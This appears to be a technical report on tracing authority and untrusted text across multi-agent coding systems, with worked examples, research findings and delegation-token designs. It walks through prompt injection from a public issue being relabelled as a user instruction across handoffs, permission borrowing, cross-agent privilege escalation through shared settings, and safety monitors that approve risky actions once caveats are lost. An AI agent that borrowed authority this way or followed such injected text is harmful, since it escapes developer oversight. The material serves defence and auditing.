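By default, ZeroClaw does not let an agent hand a task to a different agent. An administrator must allow it in the caller's risk profile, a named set of limits, and the target must have the same profile. This prevents an agent with strict limits from calling one with loose limits. ZeroClaw has no separate list of permitted pairs, so if *n* agents share a profile that allows delegation and all have the delegation tool, *n*(*n* − 1) handoffs are possible. That is 20 for five agents and 30 for six.

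Credentials are the weakest part of most of these arrangements, because a child agent often uses its parent's. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise against running agents under shared credentials or those of the person they act for. Their framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends giving each agent its own identity, traceable to a named owner. If a parent and child share one connection to a code host, the host's log will probably show the same account for both.

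### Authority held and authority reachable

The authority an agent holds is what it can do itself through its tools, credentials and file access. Its reachable authority, or reach, also includes the authority of every agent that will act on its messages without an independent check. A permission file can show at most the authority an agent holds, so to find its reach, an auditor also needs to know how the agents work together.

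Let held(*a*) be the set of actions agent *a* can perform itself. Let deputies(*a*) be the set of agents that act on *a*'s messages without an independent check. Then

reach(*a*) = held(*a*) ∪ reach(*b*₁) ∪ reach(*b*₂) ∪ …

where *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the members of deputies(*a*). Two agents can be each other's deputies, which makes the definition circular, so reach means the smallest sets that satisfy it. In practice, an auditor starts with *a*, follows every link from agent to deputy, and adds what each agent holds the first time it appears.

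For the bug fix in the running example, suppose that

- held(orchestrator) = {read}
- held(researcher) = {read}
- held(coder) = {read, edit, test}
- held(releaser) = {push, deploy}

The orchestrator acts on reports from all three subagents, and each subagent acts on tasks from the orchestrator. The orchestrator is therefore the researcher's only deputy, and all three subagents are the orchestrator's deputies.

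The researcher starts with {read}. The orchestrator acts on its report but adds no new action, because it also holds only {read}. The coder acts on the orchestrator's task, which adds {edit, test}. The releaser does too, which adds {push, deploy}. So

reach(researcher) = {read, edit, test, push, deploy}

although the researcher holds only read access. The table shows the same calculation for every agent, and what changes if the developer must inspect and approve each release.

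| Agent | Holds | Reach without a check | Reach if the developer checks each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | read | read, edit, test, push, deploy | read, edit, test |
| Researcher | read | read, edit, test, push, deploy | read, edit, test |
| Coder | read, edit, test | read, edit, test, push, deploy | read, edit, test |
| Releaser | push, deploy | read, edit, test, push, deploy | read, edit, test, push, deploy |

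Without a check, all four agents have the same reach, because one orchestrator acts on every report and every subagent acts on the tasks the orchestrator assigns. Taking a tool away from the researcher would not reduce its reach as long as another agent in the group holds the same tool. The developer's check does reduce the researcher's reach, because the releaser no longer acts on the orchestrator's message alone. The releaser's reach stays the same, since the orchestrator still acts on the releaser's reports. This matters less if the releaser never reads anything a stranger wrote.

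Reach describes the worst case. The releaser might question a strange task, and the researcher might be able to cause some deployments but not others. The sets show only that nothing except the models' own judgement would prevent a false report from leading to a deployment.

The calculation is also only as accurate as the list of deputies. Reid and colleagues count written files, like messages, as links between agents. In the example, the releaser may run a build script that the coder has edited, which makes the releaser a direct deputy of the coder. A developer who approves the release based only on the orchestrator's description would miss a change to that script. To remove the link, the developer has to inspect the change.

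A check is independent if it relies on evidence that the sending agent could not have written or changed. A policy check that looks only at the releaser's permissions does not test the message. A second model that reads only the orchestrator's summary has no better evidence than the releaser. Even with separate evidence, two models may make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An auditor should therefore hesitate to remove a link just because another model reviews the message.

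An agent can also hold more permissions than it appears to. The coder in the example can edit and run tests, so it can do anything a program can do under the account that runs them. If that account can read a file containing the deployment token, the coder holds the permission to deploy, even without a deployment tool. The entry for any agent with a shell should include everything its account can read, change or contact within the sandbox.

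### Borrowing a permission

Permission borrowing occurs when an agent without a permission gets an agent that has it to perform an action. Reid and colleagues describe two ways this can happen and treat both as confused deputy failures. The agent may ask an existing agent that has the permission, and that agent accepts the request as legitimate. If agents can start other agents, it may instead configure and start a new one with the permission and give it the task.

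Reid and colleagues argue that language models are especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind a prompt. They reason from how these systems work and do not measure how often borrowing succeeds.

Borrowing is hard to recognise because ordinary delegation can involve the same messages and permissions. In the earlier replacement package example, the coder installs something that the researcher could not have installed. If the package does fix the bug, the system is working as intended, but if the stranger made up the fix, the stranger has borrowed the coder's permission through the researcher.

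Reid and colleagues propose that an agent should not be able to delegate more authority than it currently has. This would stop a read-only agent from starting one that can write. In the example, it would also stop the orchestrator from giving work to the releaser unless the orchestrator had permission to deploy, which would undo the reason for having a separate releaser.

Their other principle fits the example better. An agent should not treat a message from another agent as proof of authorisation, and each privileged action needs a check against current authority. The orchestrator could then propose a release but not authorise it. The releaser would wait for the developer to approve that particular change through a channel the orchestrator cannot write to. A short-lived credential that works only for that release would further limit the authority anyone could borrow.

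Whether an agent can borrow permissions by starting another agent depends on the product's rules. Codex's default limit of one layer prevents a subagent from starting another, although the subagent can still influence its parent. In ZeroClaw, starting a copy adds no permissions, because the copy has only its parent's. In Kiro, the orchestrator can start only the agents on its list, and the user must approve each one unless it is allowed to run without prompts.

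Claude Code needs more attention because its subagents can start other subagents by default. Anthropic advises removing the Agent tool, which starts subagents, from any subagent that should stay read-only, such as a reviewer. Listing the permitted agent types in the reviewer's definition is not enough, because Claude Code ignores that list unless the agent runs as the main session.

When an agent can start others, the auditor should count every agent it could start as a deputy, even if none is running. Otherwise the map will show only the reach the agent has used so far.

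### Permissions that spread through shared settings

Authority can also spread without any agent asking for help, because several agents read the same settings. Suppose the coder subagent is running in the background and needs permission for a test command. The developer allows it for the rest of the session, thinking only about that subagent. Claude Code applies the permission to the whole session, so it also covers the parent agent in the main conversation.

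A permission meant for a plugin's subagent, the least trusted agent, can also extend to all the others. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores certain settings in a plugin's subagent definition, including its permission mode and MCP servers. A developer who wants the subagent to do more can add a rule to the session's settings, but Anthropic warns that the rule applies to the entire session.

Settings can also change while agents are running. Claude Code normally detects an edited subagent definition within a few seconds and uses the new version the next time it delegates. The map should therefore treat write access to settings as authority. If agent *a* can change the settings that agent *b* loads, *a* can act through *b* to do whatever those settings could allow. Write-protecting these files removes that path.

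The agents can come from different vendors. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) reports security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that one coding agent could widen another's permissions by changing its configuration. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) found that parties allowed only to answer permission prompts could alter the rules for later requests.

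A harness can prevent this kind of change by recording who wrote each rule and not letting any party lift another's restriction. Suppose a developer forbids all agents from reading a file of secrets, and a security plugin forbids pushes during a release freeze. When the freeze ends, the plugin should be able to remove its own rule but never the developer's.

Fei and colleagues prove which changes a harness can safely accept, depending on what it records. Let *P* be the current set of rules, *M*(*P*) the set of actions those rules deny, and *u*(*P*) the rules after a proposed change *u*. A harness that does not know who wrote a rule has to treat every rule as if the person running the agent wrote it. It can safely accept *u* only if

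*M*(*u*(*P*)) ⊇ *M*(*P*)

which means that every action denied before the change is still denied after it. Such a harness would protect the secrets, but it would also refuse to let the plugin end the freeze.

Now let *P*<sub>c</sub> be the rules that party *c* wrote. A harness that records authors can accept a change from party *e* if

*M*(*u*(*P*)<sub>c</sub>) ⊇ *M*(*P*<sub>c</sub>) for every party *c* other than *e*

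The plugin can then remove its own rule on pushes, because the developer's rules still deny everything they denied before. The harness still rejects any plugin change that would weaken the rule on secrets.

Each party needs its own label. If two plugins share the label "plugin", the harness cannot let one remove its own restriction without also letting it remove the other's. With separate labels, the harness only needs to check that every rule a change deletes or replaces carries the sender's label. This check rejects some harmless edits, but the harness never has to work out whether two rules cover the same actions.

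Labels also make it easier to remove an extension's rules. Gemini CLI marks each rule from an extension with the extension's name and deletes exactly those rules when the extension stops. According to Fei and colleagues, Claude Code does not record who added each rule. Anyone removing a plugin's rules therefore risks deleting an identical rule that the developer wrote.

Authorship records do not protect an allowlist, such as the list of hosts a sandbox may contact, because a host added by any party becomes reachable for everyone. The harness must refuse additions from unauthorized parties or take the list from a source they cannot change.

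Fei and colleagues' conditions correctly predicted whether the operator's restrictions would survive in all thirteen permission designs they tested, which came from ten agent systems. Enforcing these conditions would probably disrupt few plugins, since only two of the 2,227 they examined send rule changes. Until a harness records who wrote each rule, an organisation that uses Claude Code can keep its most important restrictions in the managed settings, where answers to permission prompts cannot change them.

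## Following untrusted text from one agent to the next

A permissions map shows which agents can act on a message, but not who originally wrote the text in it. In the running example, nothing in the releaser's task shows that a stranger recommended the package it deploys. To find such a case, an auditor needs to know how a model decides whose instructions to follow, and where the information it uses to decide is lost.

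### How models rank instructions

Developers train their models to rank instructions by source. The system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools, which includes any file or web page the agent reads. Wallace and colleagues proposed this ranking in 2024. Providers now describe such a ranking in their specifications and usually enforce it through dedicated training, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

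*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the rule for *k* levels, from *L*<sub>0</sub> at the top to *L*<sub>k−1</sub> at the bottom. If instructions at *L*<sub>i</sub> and *L*<sub>j</sub> conflict, and *i* < *j*, the model must follow the one at *L*<sub>i</sub>. If they are compatible, it follows both. With five levels (the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for one user, the user's message, and data or tool output), the model must correctly resolve conflicts between ten pairs of levels.

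Models learn how to rank instructions from examples of conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite half of a set of user prompts so that they contradicted the system prompt. It then trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for working out which instruction took priority.

An agent still has to consider tool output, even though it ranks at the bottom of the instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that no message is inherently an instruction or data. The same email can be information in one conversation and, in another, an implied request to share something the system prompt protects. A bug report is similar because the developer wants the researcher to use what the stranger wrote about the bug, and "replace this package" is both information and an instruction.

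The ranking works only if each message is labeled with the right role. The harness does this by putting a marker before the message. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that existing methods assign trust through a few such roles (system, user and tool), which are fixed during training. None of these roles is for another agent, so the harness has to present an agent's message under one of them.

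### What a handoff does to the label

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the developer. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. "Inside the subagent, the orchestrator's instruction is the user message", so a subagent's task looks as though the user authorised it. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates the task, while the task is still recognisable as an agent's choice.

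The stranger's recommendation enters the researcher's context as tool output, which has the lowest rank. If the researcher repeats it and the orchestrator writes it into the coder's task, the coder reads it as a user message and gives it a user's priority, as it was trained to do. The stranger does not have to trick any model, and no model breaks the ranking. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) found that this kind of relabelling affected all six coding-agent harnesses tested.

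The handoff doesn't record who made the claim or that the developer never asked for the change. Comparing the subagent's task with the developer's own messages shows which requirements were added along the way. Here, the developer asked for a bug fix, but the coder's task names a package. Most such additions are legitimate because the orchestrator's job is to add detail, so the comparison only identifies which requirements need to be traced to a source.

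Anthropic hides tool output from the classifier that checks the agent's actions, so that hostile text in the output can't influence it. But if the agent acts on a job the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent found in a query result from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better resistance to prompt injection.

### Summaries

A summary can repeat a claim but omit the reason to doubt it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tests the effect of this omission on 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, each of which would be legitimate only with verified authorisation. A model acting as safety monitor read a claim that the action was authorised, either marked as another agent's unverified assertion or left unmarked. Removing the marking raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for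 Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Five ordinary summarisers dropped the unverified status in 10% to 13% of 60 outputs. Even when the status stays in the text, monitors may not act on it. When Hu replaced a poor summariser with a better one in a longer chain, the share of notes that kept the caveat rose from 59% to 98%, yet the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The better summariser tended to state the authorisation in the main clause and leave the caveat for the end, where the monitors no longer connected it to the authorisation. These failures occurred without an attacker, but most of the models tested are small and several are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current coding agents.

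A harness also summarises an agent's own conversation when the context window fills up. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested this step in nine coding harnesses and found that outside text could appear in the summary as the user's instruction. This happened in 87% to 100% of tests on the five harnesses that first flatten the conversation into plain text, and in none on the four that keep each message's role in a separate field.

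An auditor should compare a summary with the original claim by claim, looking for claims stated as fact where the original had "the reporter says" or "not confirmed". Searching the summary for those words isn't enough, because they may still appear in a sentence that no longer qualifies any claim.

### Memory and shared files

Notes that an agent saves for later sessions lose their unverified status more often. Hu also had five models compress notes marked as unverified into a total of 250 memory entries. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the entries lost that marking. In a full chain of summariser, memory and monitor, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%.

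*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two stages of damage to a note. First, the note loses the record of its source or author. Later components then treat it as more authoritative than it was, so a remark from a web page can pass for a user preference or an approved policy. The note can also widen in scope, as when an agent turns advice about one bug into a rule for every project.

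Filtering out untrusted entries after an agent summarises its notes does not work well. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested such a filter, and it failed because the summarised entries no longer showed which were untrusted. The source has to be recorded before the agent summarises. According to the same paper, a low rate of immediate attacks does not make a memory safe, because a later session can still retrieve the rewritten text. The signs of trouble are entries with no source or session attached, and entries worded as rules where the transcript contains only a suggestion.

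Agents also pass text to each other through the repository. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that agents built on four families of models followed instructions planted in project documentation. It proposes ranking documentation from cloned repositories below the user's instructions. But following documentation is part of a coding agent's job, so an agent that distrusted every setup guide would be much less useful.

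If a coding agent copies advice from an untrusted source into the project's instruction file, later agents will load it as a standing rule. The file's history may show which account made the change, but not what the agent had read beforehand. An auditor should therefore look for edits to instruction files or build scripts during tasks that did not call for them.

### Results returned to the parent

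Subagents' reports leave out most of the evidence, so when the reports conflict, the orchestrator has little basis for choosing between them and may give too much weight to a subagent's display name.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this decision, with 1,890 tasks and 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness. In each task, one of four subagents had a risky goal, such as following an instruction planted in a web page, while the other three served the user. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 in the OpenClaw harness to 100% for Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96.

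Acting on the risky response was most common in the systems that ended with the least damage, so the 72% does not measure the rate of harm. The runs in which the orchestrator consulted all four subagents are more useful to an auditor. A safer response was available in 84.0% of those tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%, so the orchestrator usually had better evidence and did not use it. Swapping the displayed model families nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. Hiding the model families helped most consistently of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried.

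This failure shows up as two contradictory reports followed by a task that adopts one of them without explanation. It is visible only if the harness keeps every report, including those the orchestrator ignored.

### State left by one pipeline stage

In a build pipeline, one stage may write a file, variable or comment that the next stage reads, usually with no record of who could influence the content. Elad Meged, a security engineer who tested pipeline agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the result in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. Each stage's decision was reasonable by itself, but later stages relied on an earlier judgement of "safe" without checking whether it still held. The handoff loses the condition attached to that judgement. For example, a command that only reads files is harmless as long as its output stays private,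 but less so when the next stage publishes that output.

Meged recommends tracing every path by which an agent's output, or anything the agent can influence, reaches a later stage with different privileges. An auditor can do this without an incident to start from, by reading the workflow definitions and looking for a stage that holds a credential and takes input from somewhere a stage without one can write. In the example, a release pipeline that starts automatically when the coder's change arrives fits that description.

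### How models treat requests from other agents

The starkest result comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), which kept the agent's structure constant and varied where a harmful request came from. Every model tested carried out the request when another agent made it. The study concludes that models seem to apply a different security policy to other agents than to people or outside documents. Those models are old, and newer ones appear to draw finer distinctions.

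*The Troy Moment* (2026) gave current models a task they could not complete within the rules. Some cases included information about what other agents had done, and others included a forged authorisation. Anthropic's Fable did not treat the other agents' behaviour as permission, and Google's Gemini treated it as a security matter. OpenAI's Sol largely disregarded it but took the forged authorisation seriously as a possible source of authority. These findings describe the models' reasoning and do not include rates. They matter here because a handoff turns a peer's opinion, which the models might have discounted, into what looks to the subagent like an order from the user.

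*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents believe what upstream agents tell them, as distinct from whether they obey instructions. A receiving model answered questions from its own evidence, with and without a message from an upstream agent. Of 2,667 questions that the receivers could answer correctly alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing the message, and the rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and benchmark. The researchers audited 82 such errors and found that in 77 of them the receiver had adopted the upstream agent's wrong answer.

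Calling the sender a teammate, calling the message unverified tool output, or giving no source made no clear difference to these errors, though some of the comparisons were too small to rule out a difference. The test also covered only answers to questions, not requests to act. Discarding upstream messages is not a remedy either, because removing a correct upstream answer lowered the receivers' accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points.

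Labelling text as the agent's own did have a clear effect. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) swapped an agent's previous answer with that of a peer who disagreed, without changing the wording of either. The peer's answer, now labelled as the agent's own, gained 0.75 logits of influence on a Qwen model, 1.09 on a Llama model and 1.30 on a Gemma model. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A similar effect may occur when an agent reads another agent's note as its own memory.

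*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports how OpenAI's two gpt-oss models handled conflicting instructions from a user and a tool. Among replies that obeyed one of the two, the models followed the user 77% and 69% of the time. The ranking therefore gives a user message an advantage, which the stranger's text gains when the harness relabels it, but the models follow even a correctly labelled tool result fairly often.

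### Tracing the public issue

An auditor can follow outside text through a finished job in five steps:

1. Give every outside source an identifier. This includes the issue, each comment, web pages, package documentation and replies from other vendors' agents. Record the author and the role under which the harness first presented the text.
2. In each message an agent sent afterwards, underline the claims and instructions that the developer's own messages do not contain.
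3. Find the earliest text containing each one, and copy that source's identifier next to it.
4. Note the role the message had in the recipient's input, and whether the recipient could have named the source from what it received.
5. Continue until an agent acts, treating files, memory entries and pipeline outputs as messages too.

The mark disappears at the first handoff where the answer in step 4 is no. Here is the trace for the replacement package:

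| Handoff | What the message contains | Role in the recipient's input | Can the recipient name the stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue to researcher | "Package B fixes this", under the stranger's account name | Tool output | Yes |
| Researcher to orchestrator | "The fix is to replace A with B" | Subagent's report | No |
| Orchestrator to coder | "Replace A with B and run the tests" | User message | No |
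| Coder to orchestrator | "Replaced A with B, all tests pass" | Subagent's report | No |
| Orchestrator to releaser | "Deploy the tested fix" | User message | No, and the package name has gone too |

The researcher's report omits the source of the text, and the text gains authority at the next handoff. These faults need different fixes, because even if the researcher cited the issue, the orchestrator could still leave the citation out of the coder's task. In the last row, "tested" also reads as if the whole change had been verified, when the tests showed only that the program works with package B, not that B is safe.

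The trace depends on whether the harness kept the subagents' transcripts. If it didn't, or if another vendor's agent did the work, the auditor should record the source as unknown rather than assume it was the developer. A team can look for these gaps before an incident by putting a harmless, made-up reference number in a test issue, running the usual job, and searching every later context for the number. This finds copies but not paraphrases, so a failed search doesn't prove that the text stopped there.

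### What the harness would have to carry forward

To keep provenance, a harness would have to store a small record with each claim that passes between agents. The record needs the claim's source, author and original role, whether the user approved it, the evidence for it, and its handoffs so far. It should sit in a field separate from the message text, because a model can drop anything recorded only in the text when it rewrites the message. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a framework of this kind in five-stage chains. Claims kept their meaning better and picked up fewer unsupported additions than when agents exchanged plain text. The framework neither checks whether claims are true nor blocks any.

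The verification status needs an entry separate from the source. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the risky actions when the note was marked unverified, but 87% when it recorded only that the requester had reported the authorisation.

Linking a new sentence to an old record is the hard part, because the harness cannot detect which part of its input a model used. It could treat every message as derived from everything the sending agent had read. That is safe, but it would mark every task after the researcher's first report in the example, including the harmless ones. It could instead match claims individually. Dabirsiaghi tested a check in ordinary code that compares what a summary attributes to the user with the messages the user sent, and relabels anything without a match. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content.

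Even a complete and correct record will not make a model obey it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, added one competing statement to otherwise identical tasks and changed only the marker showing whether its source was trusted. The statement lowered the models' support for the correct action by 2.08 on a log-odds scale when marked as trusted and by 1.10 when marked as untrusted, so the untrusted marker removed about half of its influence. Numbering instructions by priority does not ensure obedience either. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, and none followed the declared order of even two priority levels in 95% of usable replies. At most 2.92% of the replies that chose a side mentioned a conflict. The instructions in these tests were short and artificial, but an auditor should not expect an agent to report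 that it has set a rule aside.

Part of the reason may be that models identify a speaker largely by how the text sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a classifier to read from a model's internal state which role it assigns to a passage. They found that the model treated text written like a user's message as the user's, even when it was marked as coming from a tool. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. An orchestrator writes tasks the way a user would, so the wording would suggest to the coder that they came from a user, even if the harness labelled the message correctly.

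The record therefore has to reach something other than a model. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* found that readable notes about the source did not stop harmful actions without a check at execution. The check also failed on its own, because without reliable provenance it blocked actions the user had confirmed. With both reliable provenance and a check, a policy check could look up package B before the coder installs it, find that the only source is a stranger's comment, and ask the developer.

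## Narrowing authority at each handoff and checking every action

Before the coder installs package B, a policy check needs to establish who recommended the package, which agent is asking to install it, whom that agent works for and what that person allowed it to do. An agent's credential can carry the last three facts, provided the agent has a credential of its own.

### Impersonation and delegation

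An agent that uses the developer's credential is impersonating the developer. The code host lets the agent do everything the developer may do and logs only the developer's name. In delegation, the agent receives a separate, more limited credential that names both the agent and the developer it acts for.

Impersonation is easy to implement because a program only has to pass on the user's token, as Red Hat explains in a post about its own delegation system. An attacker who takes over the agent can then do everything the token allows.

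OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting a program act for a user, was designed for cases where a person is present to give consent and one program calls one service. A coding agent may act hours after the developer's last message and call several services in one job. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that organisations applying OAuth to agents unchanged end up with either impersonation or broad, static API keys.

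No single kind of credential solves this, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues. An API key works for whoever holds it. A login token proves who the user is but does not authorise an action. A workload identity, which a platform gives to a running program, shows which program is calling but not for whom. The review recommends keeping an agent's identity separate from its permission to act. The agent identifies itself when it starts, and the system issues the permission only after evaluating the user, the policy and the requested action.

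### What to grant

A subagent's grant should contain only actions that its parent holds, its task needs and the organisation's policy allows:

granted(*child*) = held(*parent*) ∩ needed(*task*) ∩ allowed(*policy*)

Red Hat's demonstration applies a two-part version of this rule. Bob, an employee, may read finance and administration documents. He delegates to an agent that may read finance and engineering documents, so when acting for him, it can read only finance and public documents. Of the five documents in the demonstration, Bob can open three and the agent can open two, one of them public.

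*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an agent operating system, allows an agent only what its developer, its operator and the current context all permit, so that one permissive policy can't override the others. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds that prohibitions must accumulate. Permitted resources and actions shrink at each handoff, while a subagent inherits every prohibited combination of actions from all the agents above it.

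If the orchestrator decides what permissions a task needs after reading the researcher's report, untrusted text in the report can expand those permissions. Muruaga's system therefore takes a declaration of the task's resources and actions when the session starts, and no model can change it afterwards. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) derives the task's needs automatically from the user's request before any agent runs.

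In the bug fix, the orchestrator has only read access, so it cannot pass the releaser a right to deploy. Giving the orchestrator that right would defeat the purpose of a separate releaser. Instead, a credential service can issue the coder's and the releaser's grants from the developer's authority. The orchestrator can request these grants but never holds them. The parent in the formula is then the developer, even though the orchestrator starts the subagent.

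### Exchanging one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way for a program to trade one token for another. The program sends a token to an authorization server, requests certain permissions (called scopes), and receives a new token. The standard covers both impersonation and delegation. According to Descope, an identity vendor, a program that sends only the user's token gets an impersonation token, but if it also sends a token identifying the agent, the server can issue a delegation token that names both the user and the agent. The user's token can also list in advance who may exchange it, in a field called `may_act`.

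The new token records who is acting in a field called `act`. When an agent delegates further, the server can place the earlier actor inside the later one. The researcher's token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "developer",
  "scope": "read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "researcher",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` names the person whose authority the token carries. The researcher is acting now, and the orchestrator acted before it. Red Hat's demonstration uses the opposite order, with the agent as the outer `sub` and the user innermost. An auditor should therefore check a system's convention before reading its logs.

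*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, says existing specifications define no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token. Descriptions of token exchange also conflict. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording human authorisation, says nested `act` fields represent the chain, while *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, says the new token does not record the original chain. The descriptions probably differ because the standard lets a server record the chain, but some servers may not. An organisation that relies on this record should test it with a delegation of at least two steps.

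Recording the delegation chain does not by itself narrow authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that token exchange reduces authority only as far as the requested scope does. A program can request and receive a scope that an earlier agent in the chain never held. The authorization server therefore has to calculate the intersection of the scopes held along the chain itself and refuse anything beyond it.

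### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every handoff. A macaroon, a kind of token from 2014, lets the holder add a restriction without contacting anyone. It consists of a list of restrictions and a signature, and each new restriction changes the signature.

The signature uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Veski and colleagues use macaroons in CAPMAS, and a version for the researcher would look like this:

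sig₀ = HMAC(root secret, "request = 4821")

sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "repository = parser")

sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "operation = read")

Only the issuer has the root secret. The orchestrator receives the first two restrictions and sig₁. To narrow the token for the researcher, it adds "operation = read", uses sig₁ as the key to compute sig₂, and hands over the three restrictions with sig₂. The researcher can add a fourth restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove the third because that would require sig₁, which it was not given. The issuer verifies the token by recomputing the whole sequence of signatures from the root secret.

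In their own tests, Veski and colleagues found that narrowing a macaroon was about 30 times faster than token exchange. Their system made roughly half as many network calls and used as little as a third of the bandwidth. It saves these calls at the handoff, but a service that receives a macaroon must still send it to the issuer for verification, because the service does not have the root secret. Biscuits, a later design, use public-key signatures that a service can verify without the issuer, but the tokens are larger and the calculations slower.

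*AIP* describes macaroons as suitable for simple delegation within one organisation's systems, where every verifier is trusted. Its own tokens add an identity for the agent and evidence of how each grant came from the previous one. The paper also reports a Google DeepMind proposal for "Delegation Capability Tokens" that builds directly on macaroons. All these tokens depend on a shared vocabulary. If the code host does not recognise "repository = parser", it cannot enforce the restriction and should reject the token.

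Holders of a macaroon can only narrow its authority, but that authority may start out far too broad. To limit it, CAPMAS compares the user's request with descriptions of all available privileges and puts a limited number of the closest matches into the first token. It captured the required privileges perfectly for about 90% of requests, in under 20 milliseconds, including in tests with more than 3,100 service functions. For the rest, the agent needs a way to request more privileges. That request should go to the developer, because by then the agent may have read hostile text.

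### Expiry, task binding and depth

In AgentKernel's design, a child agent must hold strictly less authority than its parent and cannot outlive it. A configurable limit sets how many times agents can delegate further. These rules let the system cancel a whole branch of agents by cancelling its root.

A credential with a short lifetime may still outlast the job or expire halfway through it. Surapani and colleagues use "authorization decay" for authority that was right when granted but becomes stale or excessive as the work proceeds. They recommend tracking the state of the task and the number of uses as well as the time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* gives each permission in a token its own expiry, so a releaser could lose the right to push after one push but keep the right to deploy.

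Task binding ties a credential or an approval to one piece of work. Muruaga's approval tokens work once and contain a hash of the exact action and its parameters, which is a short fingerprint that changes if they change. If the developer approves one commit and the coder then edits the build script, the new commit has a different hash and the approval no longer covers it. The developer still has to inspect the commit before approving it, because the hash only shows whether it changed afterwards.

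Muruaga also gives each session a budget, which covers the depth of delegation, irreversible effects, computing cost and the total damage its actions could do. Let *R*ᵢ be the resources that agent *i* may use, and *B*ᵢ the part of the damage budget that remains when it starts. The agent can touch a resource *r* only if

*r* ∈ *R*ᵢ and damage(*r*) ≤ *B*ᵢ

Each handoff can shrink *R*ᵢ but never enlarge it. The budget cannot grow either, because a subagent inherits both the ceiling and the amount that the agents above it have already used. An agent can therefore never reach more resources than its parent can. The proof fails if each subagent starts with a fresh budget, since an orchestrator could then exceed any limit by starting more subagents. The proof also assumes sensible damage scores, and assigning those is harder than proving the theorem.

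### Credentials for the bug fix

The table applies these limits to the three subagents. The times are illustrative.

| Field | Researcher | Coder | Releaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Source of the grant | The orchestrator's credential, narrowed | The developer's authority, at the orchestrator's request | The developer's authority, after the developer approves the commit |
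| Actions | Read | Read, edit, test | Push, deploy |
| Objects | The issue, the repository and public web pages | A working copy of the repository, and packages the project already uses | The approved commit and the service it updates |
| Ends | When it reports, or after 15 minutes | When it reports, or after 2 hours | After one push and one deployment, or after 30 minutes |
| May start other agents | No | No | No |

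The orchestrator tells the coder to replace package A with package B. The coder's grant covers only packages the project already uses, so the policy check blocks the installation and prompts the developer for approval. The prompt includes the stranger's comment if the harness recorded it. If the developer approves B for this task, the coder can install it and run the tests.

Next, the orchestrator asks for a release. The credential service shows the developer the actual commit, which includes the change of package, and issues the releaser's credential only for that commit. If the coder followed an instruction in the issue to push its work directly, the push would fail because the coder has no credential for pushing. These limits hold only if the sandbox also prevents the coder from accessing the developer's own token.

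### The transitive delegation problem

Even a carefully limited credential does not contain the user's full intention. In what Surapani and colleagues call the transitive delegation problem, the orchestrator gives a subagent a partial summary of the user's task, and the subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. The tool can check that the credential is valid, but not whether the action falls within what the user authorised.

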